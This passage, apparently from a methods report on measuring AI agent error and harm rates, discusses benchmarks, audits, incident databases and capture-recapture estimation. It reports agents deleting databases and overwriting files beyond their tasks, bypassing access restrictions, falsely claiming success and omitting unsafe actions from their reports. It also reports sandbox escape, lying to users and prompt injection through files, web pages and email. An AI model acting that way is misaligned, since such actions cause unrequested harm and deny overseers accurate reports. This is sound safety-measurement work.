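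| Wu | One personal assistant, 9 April to 2 June 2026 | Mostly its owner | 22 incidents | No number of job runs |

Four figures in this table could each be taken as the error rate for programming agents (45.7%, 40.2%, 5.1% and 1.8%), but they measure different things. Only two comparisons are reasonable. The first two rows can be compared because they use the same definition, detector and unit, although the agents and tasks differ. The interruption rates from SWE-chat and Anthropic can be compared because they count the same action in the same product. They are fairly close, but neither rate measures how often the agent was wrong.

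### Why test results cannot stand in for a base rate

Tests can produce far higher figures. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office-style tasks that involve several files and a required document. It ran every combination of four agent programs and five models on the same 328 cases. In 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68.0%), the agent attempted or carried out something that the test had defined as unsafe. In 4,344 runs (66.2%), it did so and also completed the task.

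This is strong evidence that a finished task doesn't prove a safe run, since 97% of the unsafe runs ended with the required document. The two-thirds figure doesn't apply to office tasks in general, because every test case contains a trap. The researchers took 76 ordinary tasks and added hostile content to each of them in one or more versions. This content is written to fit the task and make the agent do something harmful, such as leak data or delete files. For example, a task to write a manual became three cases, one with the hostile content in an uploaded file, one with it on a web page and one with it in an add-on that gives the agent new skills.

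The 68.0% is therefore the chance of unsafe behaviour given that someone has planted a trap. To turn it into a base rate, an operator would need to know how often its agents meet such traps:

base rate = share of sessions with a trap × unsafe share in those sessions + share without a trap × unsafe share in those

If one session in 10,000 contains hostile content, and agents respond to it as they did in the test, the first part of the sum is about 7 unsafe sessions per 100,000. If one session in 100 contains such content, it is 680 per 100,000. The test results are the same in both cases. The test also doesn't measure the second part of the sum, which includes all the errors that agents make when nobody is trying to mislead them.

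Even the first part may not hold in real work. Zhou and colleagues wrote each trap to suit its task, with knowledge of the files the agent would see, and kept only combinations in which unsafe behaviour would leave clear evidence. Hostile content on the open web may be cruder, and its effects harder to detect. The number of runs also makes the result look more precise than it is. There are only 328 cases, built from 76 tasks, and running each one 20 times shows how different agents handle it but adds no new situations.

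## How often an error leads to harm

An agent's error leads to a loss only if several other things go wrong in turn, and an operator can estimate the chance of each separately.

### The path as a product

For a given kind of work, the rate of harm is:

harm per session = errors per session × chance that an error produces an unsafe state × chance that nobody recovers it in time × chance that harm then follows

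A safeguard that blocks an action before it runs reduces the second factor, and restoring a backup reduces the third. The fourth depends on circumstances, such as whether customers try to place orders while a database is missing. The second factor was about 19% for the flight crews in Merritt and Klinect's data. Tang and colleagues give no comparable figure for agents because they graded damage instead of recording unsafe states.

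In an invented example, reviewers read 1,000 sessions and find 200 errors. Twenty of these errors produce an unsafe state. Five of those unsafe states are never corrected, and one of the five ends in harm.

| Factor | Cases | Estimate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per session | 200 in 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| An error produces an unsafe state | 20 of 200 | 10% | 4.5% |
| Nobody recovers it | 5 of 20 | 25% | 15% |
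| Harm follows | 1 of 5 | 20% | 80% |

The product is 0.001, or one harmful error per 1,000 sessions. The last column gives each factor's relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of its estimate. For a chance *p*, the relative variance is roughly (1 − *p*)/*k*, where *k* is the number of cases that went on to the next stage. The final factor has a relative variance of 0.8 because it is estimated from a single harmful case, while the error rate contributes only 1/200. The four relative variances add up to 1, so the standard error of the product is as large as the product. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 harmful errors per 1,000 sessions.

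So far, the formula gives the same answer as dividing one harmful case by 1,000 sessions. It becomes useful when the operator can measure the later factors on more cases. Measuring the error rate on ten times as many sessions would barely narrow the interval. But if the operator used triggers to find 100 unrecovered unsafe states and 20 of them had ended in harm, the total relative variance would fall from 1 to 0.24, and the interval would shrink to roughly 0.4 to 2.6 per 1,000. This estimate is valid only if those 100 states resemble the ones in ordinary work. A collection taken from incident reports would exaggerate the last factor, because harm is often the reason for a report.

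Each probability must also be estimated from only the cases that reached that stage. Suppose half of all unsafe states occur on test servers, where 90% go unrecovered but none cause harm. The other half occur on live servers, where only 10% go unrecovered but 80% of those cause harm. Harm then follows 4% of all unsafe states. An analyst who multiplied the average rate of non-recovery (50%) by the average chance of harm (40%) would get 20%.

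### Recovery by users and by agents

Tang and colleagues recorded how each breakdown ended, but found a resolution in the log for only 1,504 breakdowns (9.33%). In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, or about 45 breakdowns.

Some of the other 90.67% may have been repaired, because developers complain about failures more readily than they confirm that a fix worked. Errors that the agent fixed before anyone complained would normally be absent from the data, so the 2.99% can't be used as the rate at which agents catch their own mistakes.

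How errors were corrected varied by type. Agents corrected about a fifth of the malformed commands that had a visible resolution, probably because these return an error message at once. Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked (13.33%). Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse.

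Benchmark runs show how often agents recover from mistakes without a user's help. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs and found that 343 succeeded despite a flagged mistake, or 30.5% of the runs that had one. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 72% of programming runs but only 19% of terminal runs.

Agents recovered about as often when their reasoning acknowledged the mistake as when it didn't. In programming runs, they recovered in 76% of cases either way. In terminal runs, they recovered in 18% of cases when they acknowledged the mistake and 16% when they didn't. (The programming figures don't match the overall 72%, perhaps because some runs have no visible reasoning to judge.) Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between programming and terminal runs to feedback. A failing test exposes a programming fault, and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the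 agent never identified its mistake. Terminal tasks often lack such checks, so an agent can detect a mistake without finding a fix that works.

An operator may therefore gain more from adding automatic checks than from telling agents to reflect on their work, though Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings directional because the samples are small. Early recovery also matters because errors lead to more errors. In programming runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

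"Recovery" here means that the agent solved its task, whether or not it repaired any damage. The 65 unsafe actions that the main judge confirmed included 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going.

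The judge considered 75% of these actions irreversible. For such actions, the third factor in the product is close to one, so a safeguard has to work before the action runs. Benchmarks can't measure the fourth factor because nobody depends on the data in a test environment.

### Unsafe behaviour after ordinary faults

Agents also create unsafe states while trying to get around obstacles. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in which nobody tried to mislead the agents. The agents were given simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and met seven simulated ordinary faults. These included a missing file, a file the agent lacked permission to read, a web page that returned "not found" and a website that refused repeated requests. The main study ran eight models in four agent programs, and a smaller trial used Claude Code.

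A language model searched the logs for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as bypassing access restrictions, opening unrelated private files and falsely claiming success. It found unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%). In 406 successful runs without a fault, it found only one instance of medium severity and none of high severity. The faults appear to explain the difference, although the comparison leaves out any unsuccessful runs without a fault.

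The 64.9% is not a rate for ordinary work, and neither are the results with planted traps in *AGENTS4D*. The agents also had no user to consult, and in some scenarios the file they needed didn't exist. If an operator's agents met comparable obstacles in 5% of sessions and reacted as the agents in the experiment did, about 3% of sessions would contain unsafe behaviour.

This calculation depends on the type of fault. In runs with GPT-5, a missing file led to 132 instances of medium or high severity in 72 runs. A missing software package led to six in 72 runs, and an incomplete web page to four. The rate also depends on which model judges the runs. When Jha and colleagues gave 150 of the flagged runs to a second model, it also classified 82% of them as containing unsafe behaviour. If that held for all 1,297 flagged runs, the rate would fall to about 53%.

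The experiment counts behaviour that an agent only planned or attempted, as well as actions it completed, so it does not measure harm either. The agents' email tool only simulated sending, and an audit of network connections found no unauthorised contact with third parties. Between 58% and 85% of GPT-5's attempts at unsafe behaviour succeeded, depending on the agent program.

Agents left about half of their unsafe behaviour out of their final reports, including 41% of the actions they had completed. This affects recovery, because a user who doesn't know that an agent changed a file's permissions has no reason to change them back.

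One early trial did have consequences outside the experiment, and a reviewer who coded the original fault as a missing file would not have predicted them. An agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One contained an AI safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

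### Human approval as a barrier

Many agents ask the user for permission before running a command, which should stop some errors from producing an unsafe state. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well this works. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

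The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier, an updated version of the one described earlier, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the people who supervise an agent's longest sessions may provide the least protection.

In the published counts, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both barriers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the barriers had failed independently, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, but the actual share was 10.4%. When safeguards tend to miss the same things, an operator that multiplies their failure rates as though they were independent will usually underestimate the risk.

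Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the results to justify making it the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic tested both detectors on commands it considered clearly dangerous. A deletion aimed at a plausible but wrong folder would probably be harder for either to catch.

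Ordinary use suggests that user approval may be a weak safeguard. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most prompts probably concern safe commands, and users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they aren't base rates. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

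### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

Serious harm is usually too rare to measure well, so measuring minor errors instead is attractive. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed in the 1930s that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle.

The triangle has come to stand for two claims. One is that minor and serious events occur in a stable ratio. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that they have similar causes, so preventing minor events also prevents serious ones. The ratio could be stable without common causes. For example, minor and serious injuries could both rise with hours worked even if they had nothing else in common.

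Some analysts apply the ratio literally. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* infers 29 hidden minor-injury accidents and 300 hidden no-injury accidents from a single explosion in China, though nobody counted them.

*Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* found no evidence of a fixed ratio between harmless and serious medication errors. It notes that such a ratio would let researchers judge a new safety measure by counting frequent harmless errors instead of waiting for rare serious ones. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the proportions of different outcomes varied markedly between studies of medication errors, and concluded from thought experiments that the principle has "a dubious logical foundation". A ratio could change if, for example, a hospital stocked an antidote on every ward, because fewer errors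 would then cause serious harm even if staff made just as many.

The triangle works better as a warning sign. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether incidents at a mine in one year were associated with the chance of a death there the next year. Mines with more minor incidents had a higher chance of a death, and the association was weaker for less severe incidents, as the triangle predicts. But whether the triangle appeared depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity.

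These results don't settle the common-cause hypothesis, which the study did not set out to test. A badly run mine may have more cuts and more roof falls even if the steps that prevent cuts don't prevent roof falls. In the research that Yorio and Moore review, Wright and van der Schaaf found consistent causes for minor and severe events, whereas Saloniemi and Oksanen found distinct ones. Fred Manuele argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from lesser incidents, and that reducing minor injuries doesn't reduce severe ones in proportion.

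### Minor and serious errors in agents

A fixed ratio of errors to harm is a poor fit for agents, because an operator can immediately change the chance that an error causes serious harm by giving an agent access to live systems or removing its backups. The ratio varied even within the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, from roughly 2,100 breakdowns for each case of hard-to-reverse damage in the editor to 950 at the command line. However, there were only five such cases in the editor and six at the command line, so the difference could be due to chance.

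The same data give some support to Manuele's side of the dispute. In most of the eleven cases, agents exceeded explicit limits on their authority. Five of the eleven affected outside systems, compared with about 3% of the cases that were easy to reverse. Better code would probably have prevented few of the eleven.

Broken constraints and faulty code also appeared in the same session 0.71 times as often as would be expected if they were unrelated. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are distinct kinds of failure, but it may partly be an artefact. If the calculation covered only sessions with at least one breakdown, even unrelated types would appear together less often than chance would predict, because one type is enough to include a session.

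If serious errors have different causes from minor ones, total errors can fall without reducing harm. Suppose agents make 1,000 errors a month. Of these, 950 are leftover files, which never cause harm, and 50 are commands sent to the wrong target, which cause harm 2% of the time, or once a month on average. Halving the number of leftover files would cut total errors by almost half but prevent no harm, while halving the number of misdirected commands would cut total errors by only 2.5% but halve the expected harm.

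An operator with many separate projects could repeat the mining study on its own logs by testing whether projects with more minor errors in one month have more unsafe states in the next. The analysis would have to adjust for how much work is done in each project and what access the agents have. If the association held, the operator could use minor errors to decide which projects to inspect, whether or not those errors caused the unsafe states.

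For the gravest harms, it may be better to start from the outcome and work backwards. *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event* (Franklin, Panesar and colleagues, 2014) took this approach to a rare medical disaster, the accidental injection of vinca alkaloids (a group of cancer drugs) into the spinal canal. It examined whether national incident reports could reveal the failures that lead to it.

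An operator could do the same for the loss of a live database by counting how often an agent has permission to delete it, how often the agent connects to the wrong address, how often it prepares a deletion without checking, and how often the latest backup is too old or doesn't work. The operator can measure each of these even if no agent has ever deleted a live database. The method covers only harms that someone has thought of in advance, and few people would have predicted that a missing text file could lead to a call to campus security.

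## What incident reports show and miss

The session log in that case could not have shown the call to campus security. We know about the call because the researchers dealt with the consequences and published an account. Incident reports can capture such harm, which an audit of logs would miss. But they are a poor basis for estimating rates, because most events are never recorded as incidents, and those that are tend to be unusually visible or severe.

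### How an event becomes a record

An event enters an incident collection only if someone notices it, judges it worth reporting and reports it, and the collection's maintainers accept the report. In the invented example below, agents make 10,000 minor errors and 100 severe ones, and a severe error is more likely than a minor one to pass each step.

| Step | Minor errors left | Severe errors left | Severe share |
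|---|---|---|---|
| The error occurs | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Someone notices it | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| They judge it worth reporting | 150 | 72 | 32% |
| They report it | 60 | 54 | 47% |
| The collection accepts it | 30 | 45 | 60% |

Anyone who saw only the 75 records would think that agents rarely err and that most of their errors are grave.

Many events go unreported because nothing looks wrong. Agents often leave unsafe behaviour out of their final reports, as those in *Agent Meltdowns* did, so a user who relies on these reports may not know that it happened.

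The best figures for the next two steps come from hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff probably did not see 62% of the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but this time did not. Relias Media's *The OIG on incident reporting beyond the headlines* lists reasons including the lack of any visible error (12%), harm that seemed minor (11%) and events missing from the hospital's list of mandatory reports (9%). A developer who takes two minutes to restore a folder that an agent deleted may likewise see this as part of the job and not report it.

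People also don't report some events they know they should. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes low reporting to time pressure, fear of punishment and seeing no benefit in reporting. Some hospitals received more reports after they stopped punishing staff, but still far fewer reports than there were errors. Companies that build agents have similar reasons not to report, and Ezell and colleagues say these companies have poor incentives to share findings with outsiders.

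Collections then apply their own rules about which cases to include. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID) or to AIAAIC, another public collection, but both review submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In May 2024 the AIID held 657 cases and AIAAIC held 905. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) requires a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event, and it set aside 52 leads without that support. This rule keeps out rumours, but also events recorded only in a company's private log.

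### Reports compared with observation in medicine

Flynn, Barker and colleagues (2002) tested incident reporting against direct observation in *Comparison of Methods for Detecting Medication Errors in 36 Hospitals and Skilled-Nursing Facilities*. They drew a stratified random sample of facilities in Georgia and Colorado and applied three methods to the same 2,556 doses. Observers watched staff give the medicine, reviewers read the patients' charts, and the team collected incident reports. A companion study, *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002), defines an error as a dose that staff give differently from the order.

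Pharmacists on the research team confirmed 457 errors. Observers found 300 of them, chart reviewers found 17, and one appeared in an incident report. Even observation, the best method, missed about a third. Chart review probably did badly because a nurse who gives the wrong dose without realising it will record the dose the doctor ordered. An AI agent's closing summary is similar to the chart, but its log is more like an observer's notes, since software records the command the agent actually sent.

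Most of those errors may have been harmless, which would give staff little reason to report them. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals...*, counted only physical harm from medical care. They took 795 random adult stays from October 2004 at three large American hospitals chosen for their well-established safety programmes. They compared the trigger method with voluntary reports and with an automated search of the codes hospitals assign at discharge.

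| Severity of harm | Trigger method | Code search | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, needed a hospital stay or a longer one | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed treatment to keep the patient alive | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **354** | **35** | **4** |

Only four of the 393 events, or 1%, were reported voluntarily. Two were among the 33 events in the three most severe categories, and two were among the other 360. Classen and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting was no better at finding severe events, but four reports are too few to show whether severity made reporting more likely. Severity didn't guarantee a report, since none of the eight deaths was reported voluntarily.

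All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method, which also paid for part of the study. As a check, a separate team at one hospital reviewed the complete records of every patient in the study. The trigger method identified 94.9% of the patients this team found had been harmed, and the reporting system identified none of them.

The number of reports may not show which hospital is safer. In *What are incident reports telling us?*, a 2015 comparison of two Australian hospitals, Westbrook, Li and colleagues found no relationship between reported incidents and actual error rates. Clinically important errors occurred in 10.2% of the drug administrations that observers watched, and staff reported none of them, according to Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*.

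The National Academies also describe a 1998 study by Ashish Jha and colleagues of 617 cases of harm from drugs. Reviewers found 65% of them in patients' charts and a computer search found 45%, but voluntary reports included only 4%.

| Comparison | Events | Share captured by incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| HHS Office of Inspector General | Harm to Medicare patients | 14% |
| Ashish Jha and colleagues | Harm from drugs | 4% |
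| Classen and colleagues | Harm from medical care | 1% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Doses that differed from the order | 0.2% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Clinically important errors in observed doses | None |

The medical data don't show which of these shares is closest to the share for agents, so none of them is a reliable basis for scaling up reports about agents. An operator that had received ten reports would estimate about 70 events with the first share and more than 4,500 with the fourth.

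Hospital staff also have reporting policies and a form, but many people who use agents have neither. This suggests that reports capture an even smaller share of agents' errors. An operator could raise that share in a day by adding a "report a problem" button or by having software file a report whenever someone restores a backup. The share also depends on what the codebook counts as an error, since hardly anyone would report a leftover file.

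### Public collections of agent incidents

The registry by Kumar and colleagues is the largest agent-specific collection described here, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, 115 of which they merged as duplicates.

The registry separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The registry lists that case as a demonstration because nobody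 documented harm to a customer.

A generative system such as a language model took the action itself in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how they collected the records, not the risk of using an agent.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
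| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with realised harm would fall even if agents had become no safer. That share is 24% across all 336 records, but it rises to 31% without one security website that supplied many of them, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

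Among recorded incidents, failures with no attacker are most like the errors counted in an audit of ordinary logs. Of the 38 records of such failures in generative agents that acted by themselves, 34 involved realised harm. Only about 8.5% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in programming sessions damaged a system. The definitions differ, but the gap is about what one would expect if people rarely publish mistakes that do no harm.

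Comparisons within the registry can also mislead, because some categories contain a larger share of demonstrations and reported weaknesses than others. These make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. The overall rates of realised harm, 8% for assistants and 54% for autonomous agents, therefore make autonomy look very dangerous. Among attacks and failures in real use, the shares with realised harm are close, at 6 of 7 and 30 of 33. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

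METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR grades how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to conceal this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox as an example of exceeding the task and lying to the user as an example of concealment.

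Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR selected the 18 as the most interesting from a quick review, although it had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' capabilities and risks, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Readers can't use these counts to compare the two companies, because a developer that published nothing would have no public cases.

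The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a case in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to reach the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Press coverage determines much of what enters the more general collections. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards, with explanations written by AI. OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) covers the launch of the classifier discussed earlier, which blocks dangerous commands. The monitor labels the launch a hazard, although nobody had reported any harm from the classifier.

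Of the ten articles the entry cites, the monitor classified five as describing a hazard and five as background information. Three of the five hazard articles came from one website. The product launch therefore appears in the monitor because journalists wrote about it, while an agent's deletion of a small company's database may never appear if no journalist reports it.

The same dependence affects counts by company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. In the paper's data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's high count could reflect how many people use its products, how closely the press follows it, or how often its systems cause harm.

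Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes these three things together. Their example of chatbots and self-harm also shows that records are an unreliable unit to count. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a few of the 2025 records each summarised a great many cases. A language model estimated that the records described two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

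### What reports do better than logs

Incident reports are much better than a sample of logs for finding very rare events. If an event occurs once in a million sessions, an operator would have to read about three million random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A public collection can include a report from any session that anyone runs. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, although the lack of a report is very weak evidence that it can't.

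Reports can also describe harm to people who had no part in the session. In one of the registry's cases, an attacker's code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. An agent's log may omit this kind of harm because it happens on other computers or after the session ends.

An operator can use reported cases to look for gaps in its codebook and tests. Kumar and colleagues used them to look for gaps in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases. Every test case involves an attacker who hides instructions in the data the agent reads, so the benchmark can't test for the failures in 92 of the registry's records, which happened without an attacker.

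Incident reports are also a better starting point for finding causes, because investigators can spend days on one event. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handles that task, those tools and that information. They describe a customer-service agent that offers generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up the customer's orders, a problem that someone who saw only the advice might blame on the model.

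To tell such causes apart, investigators need more than a description of the harm. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should include from what the developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Parts that are relevant and not sensitive, or a redacted copy | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it |
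| The system | Exact version, public documentation and settings such as the random seed | Training details, records of changes and a way to run the same version again |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after |

Public reports rarely contain this much information. Ezell and colleagues find that the public advisories on the Copilot weakness described above explain what happened but not why the agent complied. The software may have failed to filter the email, or the model may have treated the attacker's text as the user's request. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources don't state whether a safeguard worked, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of access to its tools for any of the 487.

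### What the law requires companies to report

New laws will produce some incident reports that don't depend on press coverage. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) must report to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

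California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They must report four kinds of event to the state:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
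- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it comes closest to describing an unsafe intermediate state. The loss of one company's database, as in the Replit case, would normally fall far below all four thresholds.

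New York's RAISE Act will add a similarly narrow duty in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They also note that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that the two American laws don't require public disclosure. Even if every company complied, outsiders would therefore lack the numbers needed to calculate a rate.

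### Estimating unseen events from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many events two sources both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients are missing from disease registries, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites examples for cancer and tuberculosis.

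Suppose users report 40 harmful deletions by agents in a month, and the team that restores backups records 60. Twelve deletions are on both lists. Users therefore reported 12 of the 60 deletions on the backup team's list, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all deletions, their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

estimated total = first list × second list / number on both = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different deletions, so an estimated 112 are on neither. The result is sensitive to the overlap. With eight matches instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300 rather than 200.

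The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a deletion's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely here, because people both report and repair the deletions that do the most harm. In the next example, each source catches 60% of severe deletions but only 10% of minor ones.

| Deletions | True number | Reports | Restores | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
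| Severe | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Minor | 400 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 400 |
| All together | 450 | 70 | 70 | 22 | 223 |

The combined estimate is less than half the true number because severe deletions dominate both lists, which makes the overlap too large. Analysing severe and minor deletions separately corrects the estimate only if the analyst knows which characteristics affect whether a deletion gets listed. Adjustments like this cannot account for events that neither source could catch, such as an error that leaves no visible sign.

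The formula can also overestimate the total. In the 1998 study of 617 cases of drug harm, chart review and the computer search had only 12% of the cases in common, which gives an estimated total of about 1,500. But the National Academies note that different methods seem suited to different kinds of event, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

This method works poorly on public collections of AI incidents because they often draw on the same news stories. Kumar and colleagues say that the duplicates among their sources can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed. The published totals from Classen and colleagues don't help either, because the counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, which leaves no overlap.

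With more than two sources, analysts can model which combination of sources reported each event. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for groups of incidents, such as those from one period or region, and estimates the number of both incidents and deaths.

An operator that audits its own logs can estimate the reporting rate more simply by making one of its two lists a random sample. If reviewers who haven't seen the incident reports find 40 unsafe states in randomly chosen sessions, and users had reported two of them, the estimated reporting rate is 5%. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so the operator would need more cases before using the rate to scale up its reports. The estimate will be too high if reviewers miss the same events that users miss.

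Differences in reporting can distort comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded annual rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for the others, a ratio of 1.5. Correcting for missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The ratio rose to about 1.7 because the records had missed a larger share of cases among those sent to the Gulf. Similarly, two agents with the same number of incident reports could have very different error rates if one works for users who report every fault and the other runs overnight with nobody watching.

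## Telling whether the rate has changed

Suppose an operator finds errors in 10% of sessions before it installs a new model and in 8% afterwards. The new model may be better, but the operator may also have measured differently, given its agents easier work, or drawn a first sample that by chance had an unusually high error rate.

### Keeping the measurement the same

Both audits need the same codebook, detector, unit and sampling method. They also need equally complete logs, because an operator that starts storing tool results between audits will find errors it couldn't have seen before. If the codebook has changed, reviewers can recode the earlier events from the full records. Reviewers who know which sessions came after a fix may expect fewer errors in them, so it helps to mix sessions from both periods and hide the dates.

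A model judge is harder to keep fixed because its provider may replace it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, warn that scores can then change even if the judged responses don't. The direction of the change is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but a newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor, and a newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

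The remedy is to run the new judge on the old logs as well, as in this invented example.

| | May sessions flagged | June sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 12% | Not run |
| New judge | 17% | 15% |

An operator that compared the old judge's May result with the new judge's June result would report that the flagged share rose by three percentage points, although it fell by two points when the same judge was used for both months.

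If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both months, its false alarms largely cancel out:

change in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true rate

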